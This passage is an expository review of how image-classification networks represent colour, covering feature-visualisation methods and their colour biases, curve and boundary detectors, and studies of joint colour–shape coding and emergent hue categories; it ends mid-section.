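*A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) tested colour-equivariant networks, which are built so that their responses change predictably when an image's colours shift. On handwritten digits with shifted hues, accuracy rose from 86.06 to 98.04 per cent as the number of hue steps in the network increased, then declined with further steps. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, networks designed for saturation changes performed best, which the study attributes to colour imbalance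 in the collection. The most useful kind of colour tolerance therefore depends on how colours vary between the training and test images.

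## Colour and texture in feature visualisations

A feature visualisation is an image that a program builds to make a chosen unit respond strongly. Unlike an altered photograph, it can contain any combination of colours and shapes, so it can reveal a preference that no experimenter thought to test. However, its colours depend on the program's settings as well as on the unit, and the image can be vivid even when the unit's preference is negligible.

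### From noise to an image

The program usually starts from random noise and adjusts the image while the network's weights stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the goal as

x* = argmax f(x)

where f(x) is the unit's response to the image x. The program repeats three steps:

1. It shows the network the current image and records the unit's response.
2. It calculates the gradient, ∂f/∂x, which gives the effect on the response of a small change in each channel of each pixel.
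3. It moves the image a short way along the gradient, x ← x + η·∂f/∂x, where η is the step size, and keeps every value within the displayable range.

The search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

Suppose a unit responds to a single pixel with weights of 0.5 on red, 0.45 on green and −0.01 on blue. The pixel starts at mid-grey, and the step size is 0.1. Each step adds 0.05 to red and 0.045 to green, and subtracts 0.001 from blue. After 12 steps, red and green have reached 1 and blue has fallen only to 0.49, so the pixel is a pale yellow with a response of 0.945. Blue takes 500 steps to reach zero, which gives pure yellow and a response of 0.95. The last 488 steps double the HSV saturation but raise the response by only half a per cent.

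In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used the Adam optimiser, which largely removes this delay. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small but steady gradient moves a value about as fast as a large one. At the paper's learning rate of 0.05, all three channels in the example would reach their limits in about ten steps if Adam adjusted the pixel directly.

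Feature visualisation can maximise a unit's response at one position or its average response over all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the average for most of their images. Averaging favours images that repeat the preferred pattern everywhere, so the image for a unit that detects a single orange spot on blue may be filled with orange spots. The repetition then comes from the averaging and doesn't show that the unit responds only to textures.

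Without further constraints, fine noise dominates the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute it partly to layers that skip positions or pool values, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They describe three kinds of remedy, which have different effects on colour:

- Frequency penalties blur the image or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. They suppress noise but also weaken real edges, including borders between colours. They leave large areas of saturated colour almost unchanged.
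- Transformation robustness means shifting, scaling and rotating the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. These movements do not limit how vivid the colours become.
- Learned priors keep the image close to a model of real photographs. The colours look more natural, but they may come from the model of photographs and not from the unit.

### Why pixel limits produce pure colours

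Channel values are limited to the range 0 to 1, and the image that most activates a first-layer unit has every channel at one of those limits, however small the channel's weight. The image therefore contains only black, white, and pure primary and secondary colours.

A unit with red, green and blue weights of 0.5, 0.45 and −0.01 responds almost equally to pure yellow (0.95) and white (0.94), but its optimised image is fully saturated yellow. Changing the blue weight to +0.01 would make the optimised image white.

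A limit on total energy produces a different image. Let d be the image's departure from mid-grey, and limit the sum of its squared values to E². The pattern's contribution to the response is

w·d = |w| × |d| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. The contribution is largest when θ is zero, so the best departure is proportional to the weights:

d = E × w / |w|

The table compares the two constraints for a single pixel, with E = 0.5:

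| Weights (R, G, B) | Best pixel with values from 0 to 1 | Best pixel with limited energy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.45, −0.01) | pure yellow (1, 1, 0) | pale yellow (0.87, 0.83, 0.49) |
| (0.5, 0.45, +0.01) | white (1, 1, 1) | pale yellow (0.87, 0.83, 0.51) |
| (0.5, 0.45, −0.9) | pure yellow (1, 1, 0) | strong yellow (0.72, 0.70, 0.10) |

When the image's energy is limited, the first two units have almost identical images, as they should, and the third has a more saturated one. When pixel values are limited instead, the first and third units have the same image, even though white would excite the first almost as much as yellow would and the third hardly at all. The energy limit doesn't give an absolute measure of saturation, because the experimenter chooses the limit, E. If E is large enough, pixel values exceed the display's range, and clipping them produces pure colours again.

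The type of limit also affects the shape of the pattern. If a filter has weights of 0.5 at its centre and 0.001 at its edge, limits on pixel values produce full contrast in both places. An energy limit makes the edge 500 times fainter than the centre, in proportion to its influence on the filter's response.

In later layers, the colour a unit responds to most can be less vivid than the display allows. The unit described earlier, which responds most to a muted red, would produce a muted red image if the search found its peak response. A muted colour is therefore evidence that a unit's response levels off or falls at higher chroma, provided that the settings didn't mute the colour. A vivid colour is harder to interpret, because either a strong or a negligible colour preference can produce it.

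### Decorrelated colours and scaled frequencies

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, along three uncorrelated colour axes. Their program adjusted the strength of each wave and converted the result into pixels, instead of adjusting each pixel's red, green and blue values directly.

Their software library, Lucid, stores the colour conversion as a fixed matrix. elichen's *Feature-visualization*, an adaptation of Lucid for the PyTorch framework, and ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, give the same numbers:

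| | Axis 1: light–dark | Axis 2: orange–blue | Axis 3: purple–green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Length of the column | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The length of each column reflects how much the training colours vary along its axis. Measured by squared length, the light–dark axis accounts for about 91 per cent of the variation. Flachot and Gegenfurtner used the same kind of axes to describe AlexNet's kernels.

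*Feature Visualization* attributes the matrix to a Cholesky decomposition, which would make every entry on one side of the diagonal zero. A user in the Stack Overflow discussion *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset* pointed out that Lucid's matrix doesn't have this form. The users concluded that it is a different kind of square root of the colour covariance, a table of how the three channels vary together. One of them used it to recover the covariance of a dataset, up to a constant factor.

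The matrix changes which colours appear first. With plain gradient ascent, the first change in a pixel is proportional to M·Mᵀ·g, where M is the matrix, Mᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and g is the gradient for red, green and blue. The next table shows the first change from mid-grey for two filters, scaled so that the largest channel change is 0.1:

| Weights (R, G, B) | First change with ordinary pixels | First change with decorrelated colours |
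|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.45, −0.01) | +0.10, +0.09, −0.002: yellowish | +0.10, +0.10, +0.09: almost grey |
| (1, −1, 0) | +0.10, −0.10, 0: rose, hue 330° | +0.08, −0.07, −0.10: slightly orange red, hue 10° |

The matrix makes the first filter's unimportant yellow develop slowly, which is an advantage. It also shifts the second filter's hue by 40°, although that filter gives no weight to blue. If optimisation stops early, the image may therefore contain more orange and blue than the unit's weights justify. This can't explain the orange–blue drift that Flachot and Gegenfurtner found, because they recoloured photographs rather than optimising images.

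The Adam optimiser changes these proportions because it gives each adjustable value a step of similar size. A step along the light–dark axis changes the image 3.6 times as much as an equal step along the orange–blue axis and 7.5 times as much as one along the purple–green axis. Lightness patterns therefore still tend to develop before colour, even for a unit that is mainly sensitive to colour.

After the colour conversion, a function called a sigmoid maps each value v to a displayable one:

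channel value = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Lucent, another PyTorch version of Lucid, also uses this function and turns on colour decorrelation and wave scaling by default. The sigmoid gives mid-grey when v is 0, and its output never quite reaches 0 or 1. At a channel value of 0.99, a small change in v has about a twenty-fifth of the effect it has at mid-grey. This slows the approach to pure colours but does not remove the advantage they have for a linear filter.

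The conversion also multiplies each wave by a factor that is smaller for finer waves. In ryanholbrook's version and by default in Lucent, the factor is proportional to 1/frequency, so the factor for a wave that repeats 32 times across the image is one-sixteenth of the factor for a wave that repeats twice. Broad areas of colour therefore develop in fewer steps than fine textures and thin colour borders.

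Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that images made this way looked much better and developed faster. They were unsure whether the method only speeds up the search or also changes which peak it reaches. In principle, changing the coordinates doesn't move the peaks, but it can change which one the search climbs. Their images kept improving with exponentially more steps, so an image at the end of a run may still be some way from a peak.

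Two visualisations of the same unit could differ in colour and texture solely because they were made with different versions of the software. In elichen's *Feature-visualization*, the factor falls as 1/frequency^1.5, so the finer wave's factor in the example is 1/64 of the coarser wave's. By default, this program also rotates the image by up to 45° before each step, compared with 5° in the 2017 article, so stripes of one orientation build up less easily. It also slightly shrinks every adjustable value at each step, which pulls the image towards mid-grey.

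### Testing the colour of a finished image

A simple way to check whether a unit depends on the colours in its finished visualisation is to convert the image to grey and measure the unit's response again. If the response falls sharply, the unit depends on at least some of the colours, but if it hardly falls, the unit does not need them with that pattern. As with photographs, the grey version should have the same luminance as the original, or the check may measure the effect of a change in luminance instead.

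A more informative test is to optimise a second image in grey from the start, because the best grey pattern may differ from the best coloured one. The program sets red, green and blue equal at every pixel, so a linear filter responds to grey with the sum of its three weights. Dividing the response to the best grey image by the response to the best unrestricted image gives the share of the response that remains without colour. For the unit with a slightly negative blue weight, this is 0.94 / 0.95, or 99 per cent. For the unit with a blue weight of −0.9, it is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5 per cent. The grey test therefore distinguishes two units that have the same pure yellow visualisation.

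The weights of the double-opponent filter from the earlier example cancel at every pixel, so grey patterns don't affect its response. The gradient is therefore zero, and the noise never develops into a picture. This failure shows that the unit needs colour, but it doesn't show which colours or how they should be arranged.

A black-and-white detector and a unit that ignores colour can both reach their maximum response on a grey image. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to add colour to that image and check whether the response falls, or search for the image that lowers the response most.

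In *Feature Visualization*, optimising an image for a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit together produced a black-and-white mosaic. So optimisation can change a texture's colour while keeping its pattern recognisable. This doesn't prove that the mosaic unit ignores colour, because the joint optimisation may weaken one unit's response while strengthening the other's. Comparing the mosaic unit's own responses to the coloured and black-and-white images would show whether it does.

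### Holding the texture and optimising the colour

An experimenter can also fix the pattern of light and dark and let the program adjust only the colours. This is an optimisation version of Flachot and Gegenfurtner's recolouring experiment. It shows which colours most increase the response to a given texture, and by how much.

Even when luminance is fixed, the program can add texture through colour alone if each pixel's colour can change independently. For example, it can draw red and green stripes of equal luminance across a plain area. To prevent this, the program can assign one colour to each segment or adjust only the lowest spatial frequencies of colour. Both restrictions rule out fine colour patterns, so they are better for finding a unit's preferred surface colour than for studying a detector of narrow colour borders.

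The choice of texture also matters, because the pattern in an unrestricted visualisation developed together with its colours and may suit them especially well. A pattern from a grey visualisation avoids this bias, but grey visualisation may not produce a usable pattern for a double-opponent unit. Repeating the test with several photographs that excite the unit would show whether its colour preference depends on the texture.

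### Penalising chroma

A penalty makes the program pay for colour. One version maximises

f(x) − λ × g

where g is the gap between the largest and smallest channel, a rough measure of chroma, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the unit that barely dislikes blue, pure yellow scores 0.95 − λ and white scores 0.94. The best image becomes white as soon as λ exceeds 0.01. For the unit with a blue weight of −0.9, yellow wins until λ reaches 0.9. Running the optimisation with a series of penalties therefore shows how much the colour contributes to the response.

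A squared penalty, λ × g², changes the image gradually. If the response rises by s for each unit of chroma, the program maximises s·g − λ·g², and the best gap is

g = s / (2λ)

up to the display's limit of 1. With λ = 0.5, the best gap is 0.01 for the first unit and 0.9 for the second. One image is almost white and the other a strong yellow, so the saturation now reflects the strength of the preference.

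The effect of a chroma penalty depends on how large the unit's responses are, so a single penalty value is difficult to interpret. If one layer's responses are ten times those of another, the same penalty has a tenth of the effect. Dividing each response by the unit's maximum before optimisation would make comparisons between layers fairer. The penalty also suppresses colour contrast, because two adjacent areas can't differ in hue unless at least one of them departs from grey. It would therefore remove a weak preference for colour borders along with irrelevant saturation.

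### Asking for several images

A single optimised image can leave out features that a unit responds to almost as strongly as the ones shown. If a unit's response is 1 to an orange–blue border and 0.7 to a red–green one, the visualisation will probably contain only orange and blue. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention this as a general criticism of the method in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, giving the example of features that produce 70 per cent of the maximum response.

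Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert address this by optimising several images together and rewarding differences between them. For each image, they calculate a Gram matrix, which records how strongly every pair of units in a layer responds at the same positions:

G(i, j) = Σ response of unit i × response of unit j

The sum runs over all positions. The program flattens each matrix into a list of numbers and penalises the cosine similarity between the lists, while still rewarding a strong response to every image.

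For unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, a single visualisation contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. A varied set of visualisations included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seemed to detect fur texture more generally. Dataset examples broadly supported this reading. One showed a spoon that excited the unit because its texture and colour resembled dog fur, so this example does not show how much colour contributes.

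The same method can test whether a unit prefers a specific colour. A unit that adds all six colour differences may produce a red image from one noise pattern and a green one from another, so a varied set would show that it responds to many hues. If the textures vary but the colour doesn't, the unit is more likely to prefer that colour. This evidence is weaker if the optimisation did little to encourage different colours. The Gram matrix captures only differences that affect the chosen layer, and images can differ enough in texture to satisfy the penalty while all remaining blue.

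Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that rewarding differences between images can also cause unrelated features, such as eyes, to appear. A green patch in one image might be there only because the others are orange. Removing the patch's colour and measuring the response again would test this.

Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used varied images to measure which changes leave a unit's response unaffected. The low and intermediate layers of ResNet-50 showed much less phase invariance than those of VGG-19, so their responses depended more on the exact position of stripes within a pattern. This finding concerns texture rather than hue preference, but it suggests that two networks trained for the same task can need different numbers of images to represent a unit fairly.

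### Comparing with photographs

Dataset examples have colours that occur in photographs, so they are a useful check on the extreme colours of an optimised image. If a unit's visualisation is yellow but blue inhibits the unit only weakly, the photographs that activate it most should include many white areas. If blue inhibits it strongly, yellow and orange areas should be more common.

Examples that excite a unit moderately are also useful. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that a dataset search can find photographs that excite a unit to different degrees, while optimisation usually produces only extreme examples. Photographs ordered from weak to strong response could show whether chroma rises with the response, but not whether chroma causes the stronger response, because shape and texture also vary between photographs.

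Another check is to compare the visualisation with an average of the image patches that activate the unit most strongly, like the averages of Rafegas and colleagues. The average is biased towards the colours of the photographed objects, and the visualisation's colours are biased by the optimiser, so a colour that appears in both is more credible than a colour that appears in only one. Recolouring is still needed, because the unit may not depend on the shared colour.

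### How well visualisations predict responses

Engilberge and colleagues found at an early stage that visualisations correlated "only spuriously" with the colours that excited units in practice, and left them out of their study. They gave no figures for this comparison. The methods they cited date from 2014 to 2016, before Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced colour decorrelation, so their remark may not apply equally to newer images.

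The disagreement could also come from the colour profiles, which Engilberge and colleagues measured with uniform images. A border detector may hardly respond to such images even if its orange-and-blue visualisation is accurate. Measuring hue preference with the visualisation's own texture would make the comparison fairer.

Borowski and colleagues used InceptionV1 and the 2017 visualisation method to test whether visualisations help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw reference images for a unit, either synthetic visualisations or photographs that had produced extreme responses. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly excited the unit.

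Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and participants without references scored close to that. When participants saw only one reference image, they scored 65 per cent with synthetic images and 73 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and visualisations that researchers had picked for clarity had no significant advantage over randomly chosen ones.

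These results show that visualisations carry useful information, including in lower layers, where they often contain stripes, colours and simple textures. The results do not show how accurate the colours are, because a participant could choose the right photograph by matching its stripes while ignoring an irrelevant yellow tint. The advantage of reference photographs may also come partly from their natural colours, which resemble those of the photographs participants had to choose between. Repeating the experiment with grey references, or with photographs that differ only in hue, would separate these effects.

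Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave participants a harder task. They covered different parts of a strongly activating photograph with a square and asked which version activated the unit more. The experiment had more than 12,000 trials, with 323 online participants and two experts.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
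|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| synthetic visualisations | 68% |
| photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

The visualisations improved accuracy by eight percentage points compared with having no reference images, but were not substantially better than photographs. This weakens the claim that optimised images better isolate what causes a response, at least for human viewers.

The experiment has little bearing on colour because each square took the average colour of the pixels it covered. A square over grass hid the blades and shadows but kept the average green, so it would hardly change the response of a unit that responded only to that green. The task therefore mainly tests whether viewers can locate an important shape, texture or colour border. The tested units also came only from the branches with 3 × 3 filters and pooling, so they did not include mixed3a's nine black-and-white-versus-colour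 units, which are all in the 5 × 5 branch.

A visualisation can also be accurate about an extreme image and misleading about photographs. Let p be a unit's response to a texture, g the colour gap, and suppose that the unit computes

r = p + 10 × max(0, g − 0.9)

The unit ignores colour in any photograph whose colour gap stays below 0.9. An optimiser can raise the gap to 1, which adds 1 to the response, so the visualisation will be vividly coloured. Someone could build a network this way on purpose, and the optimisation would not reveal it. Showing the unit ordinary photographs in several colours would reveal that it ignores their colour.

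### Keeping the image closer to photographs

Some later methods fix the strength of every wave at its average value in photographs and adjust only the waves' positions, or phases. The program then cannot increase fine noise or saturation without limit. This also fixes the total colour variation, because an image's variance along each colour axis equals the sum of the squared strengths of its waves, excluding the constant one that sets the average colour.

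If a method applies this rule separately to the three colour axes, a black-and-white detector will get an image with as much colour variation as a colour-contrast detector. The arrangement of colours may still be informative, for instance if blue repeatedly appears beside orange. But the amount of colour comes from the photographs, so it can't show whether the unit prefers high chroma. Fixing only the light–dark waves would let the amount of colour vary, but would bring back the problem of pure colours.

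*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses distribution matching to make visualisations easier to understand and to reduce artefacts and repetitive patterns, including in newer network designs. Fewer repetitions could make it easier to distinguish a single coloured object from a texture. Matching the statistics of real images may also bring in their typical colours, so an experimenter would still need to recolour the finished image and measure the unit's response before concluding that the unit is selective for those colours.

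## How middle layers combine colour with shape and texture

A ripe tomato is red, round and smooth. A network could represent these properties in separate groups of units, so that the same units signal red for a tomato and a red bus. It could also have units that respond to particular combinations, such as red on a round surface. If middle layers code colour and form together, a unit's colour preference measured with discs may not hold for other shapes.

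### Curve detectors

InceptionV1's block mixed3b contains ten units that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Researchers have called these units invariant to colour, brightness and texture. However, the units' feature visualisations show bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, which the same researchers interpret as a sign that the units respond more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary.

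The researchers tested the units with artificial curves of many orientations and curvatures. The curves that produced the strongest responses resembled the curve in the unit's visualisation, and they raised its response up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Tests with different colours, and with filled and unfilled shapes, supported the claim that the units are invariant to colour and fill.

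Both descriptions can be true if colour adds a little to a response that depends mainly on shape. An illustrative formula is

r = s × (L + 0.2 × C)

where s measures how well the outline matches the preferred curve, and L and C are the sizes of the luminance step and the colour step across it.

| Pattern | s | L | C | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferred curve, light grey beside dark grey | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
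| preferred curve, orange beside blue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| preferred curve, blue beside orange | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| straight edge, orange beside blue | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| preferred curve, orange beside blue at equal luminance | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Adding colour to the grey curve raises the response by a fifth, while straightening the coloured curve cuts it to a tenth. The unit detects the curve in any colours that differ in luminance, so it is fair to call it "invariant". Optimisation exaggerates small preferences, so the vivid hues in the visualisation show which colours the unit prefers but not how strongly it prefers them.

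Measuring how much colour changes a unit's response would take many drawings. Tiny differences in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations, so comparing one grey curve with one coloured curve would be unreliable. An experimenter could draw the same large set of curves in grey, in colour with the same luminance step, and in colour at equal luminance, then compare the average responses.

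One of the researchers labelled more than 800 patches of photographs by hand for a single curve unit, without seeing the unit's responses. Patches labelled as clear or imperfect curves accounted for about 55 per cent of its total response. Some of the rest could come from colour borders or other patterns, although many of the remaining patches contained faint curves that the labeller had missed.

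### From fine detail to object boundaries

Object edges often coincide with a change of colour, but a grey bird in front of a blurred grey wall differs from the wall mainly in sharpness. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in mixed3a that respond to such differences, where a high-frequency pattern, which varies finely across the image, lies beside a low-frequency one. A typical example is a sharp foreground, such as the latticework of a microphone, against a blurred background. The units also respond to boundaries within an object, such as the one between the brushed metal case and shiny screen of a music player.

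The weights show how the units work. Their strongest inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. A simplified unit with fine detail on its preferred left side computes

r = max(0, F_left − S_left + S_right − F_right)

where F is the response of the fine-pattern group and S that of the coarse, or smooth, group. If each group gives 1 for its own kind of pattern and 0 for the other, fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right give 2. The reverse arrangement gives −2, which the rectifier sets to 0, and a uniform texture of either kind also gives 0.

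The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to confirm the two groups. It approximates a table of weights as a few components, each made up of a set of input units and a map of where those inputs excite or inhibit. The method ignores the rectifiers between layers, so the researchers also showed the network artificial wave patterns. One group's combined response was highest for fine waves and the other's for coarse waves, largely regardless of orientation.

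Colour plays a small part in this texture code. Bright greens and magentas slightly activate the fine-pattern group, which may explain why they are the only hues on the detailed side of the units' visualisations. This preference is not evidence that the units compare colours.

In mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors mainly feed boundary detectors. Among the 20 units with the largest weights from them, eight take part in detecting boundaries. Unit 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries and receives excitation from four sources:

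- high-low frequency detectors for a vertical border, whichever side has the fine detail;
- edge detectors;
- colour-contrast units;
- units that respond to the ends of lines.

A change of colour and a change of texture can therefore both serve as evidence of a boundary. If each cue contributes 1 when present, a unit with a constant of −0.5 gives the following responses:

| Border | Frequency cue | Colour cue | Response with constant −0.5 | Response with constant −1.5 |
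|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp grey feathers against blurred grey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| smooth red beside smooth green | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| sharp red feathers against blurred green | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller threshold, either cue alone can activate the unit, so its response doesn't show which one was present, while the larger threshold requires both. The positive weights establish that each cue raises the sum, but whether one cue is enough depends on the constant and the strength of the other inputs. Testing the unit on a colour border with matched texture and luminance, and on a texture border with matched average colour, would show whether either cue is enough on its own.

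Similar high-low frequency detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, at 29 to 33 per cent of each network's depth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports possible examples in an AlexNet trained on scenes, so the texture cue doesn't depend on InceptionV1's branches or on ImageNet photographs.

The boundary detectors discard information about which colours meet, but the layer as a whole may keep it. The same block contains colour centre-surround units, from which later layers can obtain the colours. Researchers need to examine a layer's units together to find out how far it separates colour from form.

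### Measuring whether colour depends on shape

In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) compared the responses of whole layers in AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a shallow recurrent network modelled on the brain pathway for object recognition.

The experiment used 50 objects that differed strongly from one another, each shown in 12 hues. The images had the same average luminance and saturation in CIELUV, a colour space based on human perception. One version of each object kept its internal texture, and the other was a uniformly coloured silhouette.

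For each object, they correlated the layer's responses to every pair of colours. The resulting list of similarities is the object's "colour space" in that layer. They then compared objects by correlating these lists. If red and orange are as similar for a cup as for a leaf, and the same is true of every other pair, colour coding doesn't depend on the object.

An example with three colours and two shapes shows the calculation:

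| Shape | Red–orange | Red–blue | Orange–blue | Correlation with the cup's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| leaf, same arrangement | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| leaf, partly different | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| leaf, very different | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.37 |

In the second row, every similarity is 0.1 lower than for the cup, but the correlation is still 1 because the pattern is the same. In the last row, red is closer to blue than to orange, so changing the shape has changed the colours' relative similarities. With 12 colours, each list has 66 similarities, and 50 objects give 1,225 pairs of lists. Taylor and Xu averaged the correlations over all pairs.

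The average correlation can be high even when different units code colour for different shapes. For example, one group of units in a layer might respond only to cups and another only to leaves, with both groups arranging the colours in the same way. The correlation would be 1, although no unit signals colour for both objects. A classifier trained to identify colours from the cup units would fail on leaves.

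Taylor and Xu make a similar point about an earlier study, which found single units sensitive to both colour and orientation in the first and last convolutional layers. Such units can coexist with a stable arrangement of colours. For instance, every unit for vertical red–green edges might have a counterpart for vertical blue–yellow edges. The measure describes the relations among colours across the whole layer, so it can be high even when many units respond to both colour and shape.

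### Results from early to late layers

In the first layer, the average correlation exceeded 0.98 in all five networks. In four of them, the researchers recorded the output of the first convolution before the rectifier, where it is still a weighted sum of pixel values. A high correlation is unsurprising for such a sum, because the image itself represents colour in the channel values and form in the arrangement of pixels.

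The correlations were still high in the lower layers but fell from the middle layers onwards. They also fell for silhouettes, so the fall didn't require differences in internal texture. In every network except GoogLeNet, the fall was steeper for textured objects, which suggests that texture adds to the effect of outline.

The result locates the change only roughly. Taylor and Xu sampled between six and nine points in each network and tested for a downward trend across them. In GoogLeNet, they sampled just before mixed3a and just after mixed3b, but not between these two middle-layer blocks. In AlexNet, VGG-19 and CORnet-S, the clearest fall began several sampled points before the fully connected layers, where each unit draws on the entire image. Those final layers are therefore not the only ones that mix colour and form.

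Several controls make the overall trend credible:

- The objects covered different amounts of the image, so the researchers repeated the test with 12 identical bars at different orientations. The correlations fell again.
- The trend persisted with another measure of similarity between responses, and with colours matched in a space that wasn't based on human vision.
- When the researchers shuffled the colour labels separately for each object, the average correlation was close to zero in every layer they tested. The measure therefore has no built-in tendency to produce high values.

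Weaker colour signals in later layers do not seem to explain the trend. They could have contributed, because small disturbances can rearrange an object's colours once a layer represents them almost identically. But the correlations fell in both AlexNet and VGG-19, even though the distances between colours grew through most of AlexNet and shrank in VGG-19. Untrained networks had the weakest colour signals of all, yet their colour arrangements varied less from object to object than those of trained networks.

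The interaction can arise, for example, in a simple unit that adds a signal for red, a signal for roundness and a constant of −1. The red signal is 1 for a red object, 0.5 for an orange one and 0 for a blue one. The roundness signal is 1 for a round object and 0 for a square one.

| Object | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| round, after the rectifier | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| square, after the rectifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
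| square, before the rectifier | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Before the rectifier, the unit's value is 1 higher for red than for blue with either shape, but afterwards the unit distinguishes the colours only on round objects. If a layer contains many such units, with different combinations of colours and shapes, it will arrange colours differently for different objects.

Rectifiers make such combinations possible, but training seems to cause most of the effect. Taylor and Xu tested 100 untrained copies each of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The correlations also fell in these networks, but much less than in the trained ones.

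The networks could have learned to combine colour with shape and texture from objects with typical colours, such as yellow bananas. To test this, the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on stylised ImageNet, in which each photograph takes on the colours and texture of a randomly chosen painting, so bananas have no typical colour. In this network, the correlations fell slightly more steeply than in the ordinary ResNet-50 for textured objects and about as steeply for silhouettes. The interaction therefore does not depend on objects having typical colours.

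The significance test overstates the evidence for the small difference between the two training sets because it treated the 1,225 pairs as independent observations. The pairs come from only 50 objects, and each object appears in 49 of them. The gap between trained and untrained networks is much larger, so this problem affects it less.

The interaction between colour and shape is only weakly related to how alike two shapes are. Taylor and Xu (2019), in *Conjunctive Coding of Color and Shape in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined AlexNet with 540 objects in 36 colours. Across its layers, the similarity of two objects' grey versions had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with the similarity of their colour arrangements. Knowing a unit's colour responses for one shape therefore gives little basis for predicting them for another, even a similar one.

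### Colour categories in a network trained on objects

A layer can mix colour with form and still let a later layer recover the colour. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They replaced the output layer, which sorted images into a thousand categories, with a new one trained to sort coloured words by hue, and kept all the earlier weights fixed.

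Each image showed the word "color" at a random position on a mid-grey background. The word's hue came from one of several narrow bands, at full HSV saturation. After training, the researchers tested the new output layer on hues from the whole colour circle. They repeated this with four to nine bands, moving the bands around the circle in 150 small steps for each number of bands, which required 900 new output layers.

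Moving the hue bands used for training can show whether the network codes colour continuously or in categories. Suppose the layer learns one class from a band at 10° and another from a band at 50°. If the code is continuous, the border between the classes should lie near 30°, and moving both bands up by 10° should move it to 40°. If the code is categorical and the network's responses change abruptly at 35°, the border should stay near 35° in both cases.

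Many borders stayed in place, and the researchers identified seven. The border between cyan and blue was among the most stable, while the one between green and turquoise was less distinct. The results overlapped 74 per cent with a simulation of fixed categories and 48 per cent with a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. They differed significantly from both, so the code is closer to categorical than to continuous but isn't strictly categorical.

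A search that used a different criterion found similar borders, again except for the one between green and turquoise. It started from 100 random sets of seven borders and, over 40 rounds of selection and recombination, favoured sets whose classes a new output layer could learn quickly. Ten people who matched coloured discs in a comparable task also divided the hue circle in a similar way.

When de Vries and colleagues attached new classifiers at five stages of the network, they found similar colour categories at every stage, starting with the first convolution and pooling step. The later stages modified these categories, for example by strengthening the border between cyan and blue. The middle layers therefore seem to adjust a division of hues that is already present in the early layers.

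The colours of the photographs probably contribute to that division. The researchers grouped the vivid hues in about 535,000 ImageNet pictures into seven clusters, and many of the borders between clusters corresponded to those in the network, though the match was incomplete. An untrained ResNet-18 also tended somewhat towards fixed borders, but with much more noise, so the red, green and blue encoding or the architecture may have some influence.

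The training task also affects these categories. Another ResNet-18 was trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, and it didn't divide the hue circle in the same way in its final layer. The colour structure of the photographs evidently isn't enough to produce the categories there.

AlexNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet V2 and DenseNet showed broadly similar colour categories, but VGG-19 did not. De Vries and colleagues suggest that VGG-19's small filters make it depend more on edges than on coloured surfaces.

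These categories are compatible with Taylor and Xu's results. A layer's response to a coloured object may contain one component that depends on colour alone and another that depends on the combination of colour and shape. The second component makes the detailed arrangement of colours differ between objects, but an output layer can give it little weight and derive a coarse hue category from the first. Words in five similar fonts also vary much less in form than the 50 objects, so the first experiment doesn't establish that the borders hold for every shape.

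### Reading colour and shape together

De Vries and colleagues also tested larger coloured shapes. They filled each of 14 hand-drawn sketches of objects, including an apple, a duck and a school bus, with a uniform colour. During training, every object had its own band of hues, with two objects in each of the seven colour categories. They then tested each object in colours from the whole hue circle, and repeated the experiment with 100 different assignments of objects to bands.

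The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

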